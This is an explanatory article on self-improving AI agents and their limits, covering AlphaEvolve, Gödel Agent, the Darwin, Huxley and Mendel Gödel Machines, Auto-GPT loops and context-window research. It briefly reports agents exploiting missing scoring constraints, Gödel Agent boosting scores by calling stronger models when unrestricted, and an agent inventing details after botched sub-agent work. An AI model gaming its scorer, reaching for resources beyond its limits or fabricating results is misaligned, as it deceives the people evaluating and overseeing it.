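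AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, works on entire code files and uses Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. One of the new solutions, in 11 dimensions, places 593 non-overlapping spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size.

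The same system discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made a key calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small case of a model helping to improve the process that produces its successors, and it was possible because a program can time a calculation and check the result.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They usually had it write programs that searched for solutions instead of writing the solutions directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. These programs were improvers, like the ones STOP wrote, but AlphaEvolve could score each one directly by the solution it produced.

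With a scorer this good, the choice of model mattered less on easy problems. On one, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total, though the small model didn't find the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, possibly because the weaker models added variety.

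### The price of an outside scorer

FunSearch only works on problems that a program can score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions under which it works best: a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a part of the program that can change while the rest stays fixed. Theorem proving doesn't meet the second condition, because it's unclear how to give partial credit for an unfinished proof. Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score didn't improve smoothly.

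Someone also has to write the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. But according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. A mathematical problem often comes with an exact definition of success, while in other work the expert may notice a missing constraint only when the system exploits it.

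The scorer can also be wrong. STOP's first scoring code gave accuracies above 1000%. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes one precaution. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for a better bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Each version ran for about five hours using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers then recalculated the final bound with exact fractions to make sure that the improvement wasn't a rounding error.

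A self-improving agent is much harder to score than a cap set, because a benchmark gives only a noisy estimate of how well the agent will do on future tasks. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine used outside scorers, which gave them an advantage over systems that relied on the model's evaluation, but their values of f were still well above zero.

### Can newer models judge their own failures?

The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 lacked the extra training that later reasoning models received. In effect, this training gives a model outside feedback before it is used, because the model earns more reward when it goes back and fixes a wrong step. It should help most in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The Qwen3 reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested didn't perform worse when their prompts contained earlier mistakes, but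 the researchers didn't ask them to find those mistakes.

To learn from a failure, an agent has to notice it and find its cause. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) tested this on 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures and online shopping. While the recordings were being collected, some agents stopped improving because they couldn't identify their mistakes, and human annotators had to help them.

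For each attempt in the benchmark, a model must answer three questions: whether the attempt contains a failure, in which steps the failure happened and what caused it. The benchmark includes only attempts with failures, so the correct answer to the first question is always yes. GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B each answered that question correctly about 94% of the time, but each got all three right in less than 30% of cases.

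In a second experiment, the researchers let agents learn from an earlier failure, then put them in a situation where the same kind of mistake was about to happen. The table covers single-step mistakes. Its middle row is calculated from the published averages and group sizes.

| The model's analysis of the earlier failure | Mistake avoided |
|---|---|
| Right steps and right cause | 48.5% |
| Right steps, wrong cause | about 21% |
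| Wrong steps, or failure not noticed | 39.6% |

Agents avoided a mistake more often only when the analysis of it was fully correct. When the analysis identified the right step but explained it wrongly, they avoided the mistake much less often. This may be because the agent then follows a misleading lesson just when it matters. The correlation could also arise because some mistakes are easier both to explain and to avoid. In group travel planning, where the analyses were worst, an agent that learned nothing from earlier attempts scored 41.1%, and six agents that did learn scored between 36.5% and 40.9%.

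Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, so newer ones may do better. But a better model doesn't help if the outside signal is wrong. Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studied agents that meet each task only once and collect lessons in a growing "playbook". On Toolathlon, a varied benchmark of tool use, they did not consistently outperform agents without a playbook. Giving the part of the system that writes the lessons its own memory brought no reliable gain on another benchmark. With a smaller model, this added memory led to a much longer playbook and worse results.

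To find out what the agents could have learned on Toolathlon, Hu used an automated procedure to audit 74 tasks that they often failed. The audit reported problems with the benchmark itself in all 74 tasks, but well-supported mistakes by the agent in only 35. In the other 39, an agent that trusted its score might have looked for a mistake it hadn't made and changed its playbook accordingly. Because Hu chose tasks that agents often failed, the audit doesn't show how common such faults are in the benchmark as a whole.

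## Dead ends and loops

An agent can get stuck in two ways. It may repeat a step within one task, such as running the same web search over and over. Or it may finish its tasks normally but keep building on a version of itself that further edits can't improve. Repetition is easy to see in the logs, and restarting the task often ends it. A dead end in self-improvement is harder to spot because every round still produces a new version and a new score.

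### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release. A user gave the agent a name, a role and a main objective with up to five sub-goals. GPT-4 then chose a command, such as a web search or saving a file. The scaffold ran the command, kept the result for later steps, and prompted GPT-4 for the next one. The program quickly became the top trending project on GitHub.

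BabyAGI wrote new tasks for itself after finishing each one, so it could easily add tasks faster than it completed them and keep working without getting closer to finishing. If each finished task leads to 1.5 new ones on average (an illustrative figure), the list is 20 tasks longer after 40 tasks than it was at the start.

Users found that Auto-GPT tended to repeat the same subtask endlessly. The journalist Will Knight asked it to find a public figure's email address, and it didn't find the right one. Avram Piltch, who tried it in April 2023, thought it might be too autonomous to be useful because it didn't ask users what they meant or let them correct its course.

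Repetition also cost money. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. A step with 6,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost 21 cents, so repeating it 200 times overnight would cost $42. One of AutoGPT's earliest feature requests, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT issues and pull requests*, was to make the agent aware of its running cost.

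Developers blamed the repetition on missing memory. A language model's only record of what it has already done is what the prompt contains. If the result of a search drops out of the prompt, the next prompt looks much like the previous one, and the model is likely to repeat the search. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the "finite context window" could make Auto-GPT go wrong. One of Richards's early requests was to save the agent's long-term memory to a file on shutdown, which suggests that the first versions lost it whenever they stopped.

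Poor memory can't be the whole explanation, because experiments on self-conditioning showed that an agent may also repeat a mistake that is in its prompt. Some loops may have had more ordinary causes, such as formatting errors. The model had to write its commands in JSON, a structured text format, and a complaint about invalid JSON drew 96 comments and a high-priority label. If the model keeps making the same formatting mistake and the scaffold can't read its commands, the task makes no progress, however good the agent's memory is.

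This kind of loop can be broken fairly easily without the agent identifying its cause. Reflexion used a simple rule that flagged repeated actions with the same result, and SICA used a second model to detect work that made no progress.

### Could Auto-GPT rewrite itself?

Auto-GPT was advertised early on as able to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The agent could write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the mistake, so the claim reasonably described how it worked on a user's code. Some observers suggested that it could do the same to its own source code, which was also a set of Python files.

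Auto-GPT's records suggest that self-improvement was planned. Richards opened issue 15, "Auto-GPT Recursive Self Improvement". It has the label "enhancement", which developers use for proposed features, and drew 271 comments, more than any other of the roughly 50 earliest issues listed by Ecosyste.ms. It is now closed and also labeled "Stale", which usually means that the discussion is inactive.

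Another early request was to let Auto-GPT navigate outside its working directory, the folder where it kept its files. If it could not leave that folder, it could not normally reach its own program. A user could have copied the source code into the folder and asked for improvements, but the task loop had no step that tested the old and new versions on the same tasks and kept the better one.

### Why keeping one version is fragile

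The simplest rule is to always build on the newest version, as STOP did, but then one bad edit can end the process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only 51.3% of new agents could still edit a codebase. If every round had that chance of success and the scaffold couldn't return to an earlier version, the agent would have about a 1 in 800 chance of still being able to edit a codebase after ten rounds.

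Always building on the highest-scoring version prevents this but can cause a different problem. Suppose an agent needs both a new editing tool and new instructions for using it. Without the instructions, the model misuses the tool and the score falls by 4 points. Adding them brings the score to 10 points above where it started. An agent that always builds on the highest scorer returns to the earlier version after the 4-point drop and never reaches the gain, unless it happens to make both changes in the same round.

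An archive avoids both problems. It keeps the version with the confusing tool and sometimes builds on it, while better versions remain available. But most rounds spent on weak versions produce nothing useful, so an archive needs a good way to choose which of them to try again.

### Gödel Agent

Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent keeps a single running version of itself and edits it in place by monkey patching, which replaces part of a program in memory while the program is running. The main function starts by prompting the model to choose an action. The model can read the agent's current code, test its current way of solving tasks, call the main function again to start another round, or replace any of the code, including the main function itself.

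The agent started with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step. For each benchmark, Yin and colleagues ran six separate attempts at self-improvement, each with up to 30 rounds, then tested the result on new questions. GPT-3.5 answered the test questions in the main comparison. The table also includes Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed program designs new agents.

| Benchmark | Step-by-step prompt | Best of seven hand-designed methods | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
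|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 28.0 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Gödel Agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search only in mathematics. Its leads on MMLU and GPQA were well within the margin of error, about 3 points for each score.

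A version without restrictions scored much higher, including 90.6 on MGSM. Yin and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from the agent sending some tasks to more powerful models such as GPT-4o. That is sensible if the only goal is a higher score, but it doesn't show that the agent had found a better way to use GPT-3.5.

The researchers also removed the agent's starting tools one at a time and measured the effect on MGSM:

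| Removed tool | MGSM score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2 |
| Calling a language model | 60.4 |
| Running code | 57.1 |
| Thinking before acting | 50.8 |
| Error handling | 49.4 |

When an operation fails, an agent with error handling stops its current sequence of actions and takes the error message into the next round, rather than risking the end of the whole run. Yin and colleagues say the tools for running code and calling models have a minimal effect because the agent can write its own versions. But the 7-point loss without code execution is fairly large to call minimal, though some of it may come from differences between runs.

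They then ran 100 attempts at self-improvement on MGSM to see how often the process went wrong. The score dropped temporarily in 92% of them, and 14% ended with a worse agent than they started with. With 100 attempts, the true share that end with a worse agent is probably between 9% and 22%. The agent terminated unexpectedly in 4% of attempts, usually because it had broken the part of its code that carries out improvements and so couldn't repair the damage.

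Most attempts therefore recovered, either by changing direction or by returning to an earlier version. Yin and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness. But the starting prompt scored only 28% on MGSM, while a hand-designed debate between models scored 39%. An attempt could end above that low score even if it stalled soon after passing it.

In a case study, the agent worked on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its use of the language model, it discarded that code and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle. In other runs it kept using the language model and made smaller gains, including more than 10 points from checking answers with code.

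Better starting methods led to faster but smaller gains, and weaker ones left more room for improvement. The agent still did not outperform Tree of Thoughts, a published method in which the model explores several partial solutions. This seems to conflict with the search program's perfect score, unless that score came from a separate set of runs. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models of the time had difficulty improving on the best known methods.

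They also point out that self-modification can itself lead to a dead end. As an agent adds code, the whole program becomes harder for the model to understand, so an agent that could revise all of itself at the start may lose that ability as it grows.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine builds new agents from many earlier versions. It started with one agent that could run terminal commands and view or overwrite whole files, and made 80 more in small parallel batches. For each new agent, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 read the parent's test logs and suggested a change, and the parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edited its own code. New agents that could still edit a codebase went into an archive of possible parents, even if they scored worse than their own parents.

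For an agent with score α (a fraction between 0 and 1) and n working children, Zhang and colleagues calculate the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and divide it by the sum of the weights of all eligible agents to get its chance of becoming the next parent. The first factor favours high scores, and the second makes an agent less likely to be chosen again once it has several children.

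| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |

An agent with no children that solves 30% of the tasks is thus more than twice as likely to be chosen as one that solves 50% and has nine children. Every agent's weight stays above zero, so the search can return to any agent in the archive.

Testing happened in stages to save money. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks. On SWE-bench, agents that still worked then attempted 50 more. An agent that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two then attempted another 140.

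The SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent had learned to view selected lines and replace specific text instead of a whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, used o3-mini to solve the tasks and Claude to edit the agents. The score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The gain held on all 225 tasks but was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

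Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler ones. In the first, the starting agent made every edit, so the archive grew but the editor never improved. The second had no archive and always built on the newest agent that could still edit code. The third kept an archive but always built on its highest-scoring agent, much like SICA.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
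| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Editor never improves | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system without an archive, which always built on its newest version, gained almost nothing. This is strong evidence that building on the newest version is a bad rule. Self-improvement mattered less than the archive, since a system whose editor never changed still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system.

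The share of new agents that could still edit code shows more directly whether the editor itself improved. It was 51.3% (about 41 of 80) in the full system and 32.5% (26 of 80) with an unchanging editor. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it suggests that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's software can also get better at changing its own. The system without an archive also had a rate of 32.5%, even though its agents edited themselves, presumably because they never became much better at coding.

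The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This small spread makes it less likely that the system's lead over the simpler ones was luck. The paper reports no standard deviation for the simpler systems or for SWE-bench.

### Did weaker ancestors lead to the best agent?

In the family tree, the line from the starting agent to the best SWE-bench agent contains two dips, at rounds 4 and 56, where an agent's measured score was lower than its parent's. A greedy search would not have built on either agent, because each one's higher-scoring parent was still in the archive. Many of the other successful lines also passed through lower-scoring agents.

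Some of these agents may not really have been weaker. With 60 tasks, the difference between two scores near 40% has a standard error of up to 9 points, so a dip may be due to chance. An archive is useful in either case, because the search can return to a change that helps later or to a good change that scored low by chance.

An archive also lets the agent try the same idea in different ways. Several branches tried to build a more precise editing tool, and their versions performed very differently. An agent that kept only its first attempt would have been stuck with that design.

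The search can still end in an agent that suits one model too closely. The best Polyglot agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three tasks out of 225 in each case. Most of its improvements apparently compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini. The best SWE-bench agent transferred much better. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%, although the search had used neither model.

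### Scores that don't predict descendants

Both SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine favour high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a good coder will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). After each search, they found the best score among each agent's descendants and calculated how strongly it correlated with the measure the system had used to choose parents. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

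| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures count agents with more test results more heavily. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that each measure accounts for, which is only about 8% to 20% for the two older systems. The correlations are probably weak partly because the tests are noisy, since with so few tasks even a perfect link between an agent's ability and its descendants' ability would look weaker.

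The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, the agent together with all its descendants. It pools their test results:

estimated potential = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solve 4 and 3 out of 10. Agent B solves 9 of 20, and its children solve 7 and 6 out of 10. A scores higher than B, at 60% to 45%. But A's clade has solved 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), while B's has solved 22 of 40 (55%), so the new system would tend to build on B.

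The comparison of correlations is not quite even, because the clade estimate includes information about an agent's descendants, while a benchmark score covers only the agent itself. Wang and colleagues left the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant out of the estimate, so that it would not include the result it was supposed to predict. They were testing whether an agent's other branches predict its best one. Such a prediction is useful for deciding whether to return to an agent, but it can't help with an agent that has no children yet.

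The system chooses parents by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution of success rates that fit the clade's results, and it builds on the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is

Beta(τ × (1 + successes), τ × (1 + failures))

where τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another chance. As the budget runs down, τ grows and the distributions narrow, so the search increasingly concentrates on the clades with the best record.

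Testing works differently too. The Darwin Gödel Machine puts each working new agent through a fixed set of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives out one task at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent only when

(number of tests so far)^0.6 ≥ number of agents

With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, or an average of 14 or 15 tests each.

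Wang and colleagues also connect the method to Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. They define an agent's true potential as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. They prove that a system with access to this value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every self-modification uses the same amount. The real system only estimates this value, by averaging over the clade instead of predicting the performance of its best member. Testing strong agents more often brings the estimate closer to the true value.

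### How much did the new search gain?

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen coding model wrote the edits and a smaller one solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
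| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The new system leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks on each benchmark, which is too small a lead to show that it finds better agents. It saves a lot of time, but partly by running many edits and tests in parallel. After 360 tests on SWE-bench, SICA got stuck in a loop, repeatedly sending the model requests that were too long for its context window.

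A longer run gives better evidence that the gains last. Over 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers then tried the resulting agent on the 207 tasks of SWE-bench Lite that it had not seen. It solved 40.1% of them, about 11 more tasks than the starting agent (34.8%) and one more than the hand-designed SWE-agent using the same model (39.6%).

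### Better search with a weak model

Search can only choose among the edits a model writes. If one edit in 20 is good, a search that tries 80 edits has a 98% chance of finding at least one good one. If one in 1,000 is good, the chance is only 8%. An archive would keep a weak model from ruining its best version, but it wouldn't make the model's next edit better.

The best test would be to run the same search twice, once with a weak model writing the edits and once with a strong one. The archive experiments don't do this, although a later one at least shows what a fairly small model can achieve. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with about 35 billion weights. They kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but changed the evidence on which the model based its edits.

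Earlier systems usually show the model one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two tasks attempted by the same agent, or one task attempted by agents from different branches. If one agent solved the task and the other failed, the model can look for what the successful agent did differently and add that behaviour to the other agent. These comparisons use results already in the archive, so they need no extra tests.

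A simple example shows why the comparison should help. Suppose a task requires ten features of the scaffold to work, and one of them is broken. After one failure, the model has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing which one. If a second task shares only three of those features and fails because of the same defect, the chance rises to 1 in 3. In the formula for expected gain, p goes up even though the model is no better at writing code. Liu and colleagues' simulations support this reasoning, but they assume that comparisons raise the chance of a successful repair. The advantage disappeared without that assumption.

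Both systems had 200 tests and created 24 new agents for each benchmark. The researchers also tried the agents developed on Polyglot on two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, not used in the search | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
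| SWE-bench Multilingual, not used in the search | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 27 points on Polyglot but nothing overall on the two unseen benchmarks, so most of that progress did not count under the definition of a stall. The Mendel Gödel Machine's gains carried over better, which suggests that better evidence can lead to more improvement with the same model. However, the test sets were small, and Liu and colleagues say that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

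Switching to a newer model appears to have raised scores more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's entire search did. Qwen3.6 solved 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks before any self-improvement, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 80 rounds. The comparison is inexact because the test sets overlap but aren't identical, and newer models may have seen more of the benchmark in training.

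This also means that the experiment provides little evidence about truly weak models. Qwen3.6 is small by 2026 standards, but it programs better on this benchmark than the models used in the early attempts. Liu and colleagues expect their method to help only if a model can work out from the logs why an agent failed. A model that writes excellent code but reasons less well in general might therefore improve itself less than its coding scores suggest.

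## The size of the context window

A self-improving agent can learn from its logs only if they fit in the context window along with everything else the model needs for the next step. In 2023, context windows left little room for logs. Windows have since grown more than a hundredfold, so if lack of room stopped the early agents, an otherwise identical agent with a larger window should get much further.

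### What has to fit

The context window must hold the instructions, tool descriptions, task, open files and history, as well as the model's reply, because the model adds its reply to the same text.

The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens in 2023. Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and task take up 1,500 tokens, the scaffold reserves 1,000 for the reply, and each step adds 500 tokens of history. That leaves 5,692 tokens for history, enough for 11 steps. At 10 tokens per line, 500 tokens is only 50 lines of code. An agent that reads 100 lines per step has room for only five steps.

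The agent's own code may be too long for the context window, even without any history. A 5,000-line program comes to 50,000 tokens, about six times GPT-4's entire window, so the agent could see at most 569 lines (11%) at once. If it changes a function, it may break code elsewhere that uses that function and not notice. If that code could be anywhere in the program, there is only an 11% chance that it is in view.

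The table shows how windows have grown, with figures from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) and *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026).

| Model | Year | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | about 4,000 (16,000 in a larger version) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 8,000 |
| Claude 1.3 | 2023 | about 8,000 (100,000 in a larger version) |
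| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 400,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 1,050,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 1,000,000 |

With a million tokens, the agent in the example could take 1,995 steps before running out of room, and the 5,000-line program would fill 5% of the window. But long histories are expensive because every step sends the whole prompt to the model again. The model processes 44,000 tokens in total over 11 steps, and nearly a billion over 1,995 steps. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but even with the discount, few developers would let an agent run this way for long.

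### Ways around a small window

An agent's history can outgrow the model's context window, so the scaffold has to leave something out. In September 2023, Auto-GPT's developers considered cutting the history, compressing it, or storing it in a searchable database from which the scaffold would insert only what the current step needed. One contributor suggested splitting a plan into steps small enough to fit in the window and giving each step to a separate sub-agent.

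Dropping the oldest messages is the simplest method and needs no extra model calls, but the agent loses whatever was in them, such as the location of a file or what it has already tried. Some of Auto-GPT's loops may have begun this way. A milder version removes only old tool output and keeps a note that the tool ran.

A summary keeps the main points but tends to lose exact details such as line numbers and error messages. These losses compound if the scaffold keeps summarising its own summaries. As an illustration, if each round keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, only 59% remain after five rounds. A false statement in the summary can also persist for a long time, as happened with Gemini's search for the Tea in Pokémon.

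A vector database stores each piece of text with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To find relevant text, the scaffold computes an embedding of the current query and compares it with the stored ones, usually by their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The closer the similarity score is to 1, the more alike the two texts should be in meaning. Searching by similarity works well when the useful note resembles the query. But an agent about to rewrite its file editor may need a note about a test that failed because a folder name contained a space, and a search for ways to improve the editor might not find it. Auto-GPT's developers also pointed out that a memory system uses extra tokens and may help only in long runs.

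*AgentLongBench* (2026) compared models that had the full history in the context window with versions that used memory systems. The full history worked better at most lengths. One memory system, MemoryOS, was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but got worse quickly as the history grew. Performance with ordinary retrieval was stable but much lower.

Sub-agents each start with a fresh window and return a short result. The main agent has to tell them everything they need to know, and it often fails to do so. Zeng and colleagues' LOCA-bench tests agents on 15 kinds of office task, such as collecting exam times from a course website and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. When the tasks involved 128,000 tokens of data, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of them in a simple loop but only 26.7% in an Anthropic scaffold that offers sub-agents. In some tasks, the model started many sub-agents without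 giving them the tools they needed, then had to redo the work itself and made up some of the details.

Training may make sub-agents more useful. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a model trained to split a long document among agents each limited to 8,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's window in 2023.

Zeng and colleagues also tried other methods on the same tasks:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
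|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Removing old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Summarising the history | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Saving notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

With 75 tasks per score, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Calling tools from code raised all three models' scores by about 9 to 13 points. The model writes a short program that runs the tools and returns only the final result, so the raw data never enters the context window. This loses less information than removing or summarising text afterwards, but the model must be able to write the right program before seeing the data.

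### Lost in the Middle

A model may also fail to use text in its window. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained a question and several short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which had the answer. A search program chose the others, which were on related subjects. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer.

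With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, the models answered this share of questions correctly:

| Position of the right passage | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo (16K) | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 75.7% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 63.1% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the passage containing the answer came first and worst when it was in the middle. With no passages, it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle of the prompt. The version with a context window four times as large had almost the same scores. Claude 1.3 was much less sensitive to position. GPT-4 scored higher than the others but also did worst when the passage was in the middle, though the researchers tested it on only 500 questions because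 of the cost.

The researchers also gave the models a list of paired random codes and asked for the partner of one code. With 300 pairs, the 16K version of GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 45.6% right when the relevant pair was in the worst position in the list. When the researchers put the question before the list as well as after it, the score rose to 100%. Repeating the question made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, so it seems to help a model find an exact match more than it helps with understanding.

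In an agent's prompt, the instructions usually come first and the latest steps last. The middle contains the older steps, including failed attempts the agent should not repeat.

The pattern changes with longer prompts. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with up to 128,000 tokens and found that models were generally biased toward the most recent text. In long prompts, they often found information in the middle more easily than at the start, where an agent's instructions usually are.

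### Newer tests of long inputs

Leading models can now easily find a single fact in a long text, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes RULER, a standard long-input test, as largely solved by them. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on many of the basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder.

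Agents do worse when they have more data to read. The table shows the share of LOCA-bench tasks that agents completed at each amount of data.

| Tokens of data | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 78.7% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
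| 256,000 | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 6.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash lost two-thirds of its score by 128,000 tokens, although its window is eight times that size. But the longer tasks also involve more work, with more courses to look up and more emails to read, which would lower the score even if the model handled long prompts perfectly. In one case, an agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop, found none that matched and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. In another, it correctly read a measurement as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46.

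Models also differ in how well they use large windows. On *AgentLongBench*, Grok 4.1 still scored above 50 with 2 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 got much worse beyond 256,000 tokens, and by 1 million they scored below 40 and below 30, respectively.

These tests add length and content together, so they can't show which of the two causes the decline. Du, Tian and colleagues tried to separate them in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They put filler text between the information and the question in short problems, and checked whether the model could still repeat the information word for word. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy at answering them still fell by 24.2%.

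Blank space as filler also reduced accuracy, though not always. On school mathematics, 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Claude 3.5's by 6, but raised Gemini's by 6. Claude's figures may be unreliable, because the paper lists identical results for two different tasks. In the strictest test, the researchers blocked the open models from attending to the filler but kept the information and the question just as far apart. Accuracy still fell, so they concluded that length alone reduces it.

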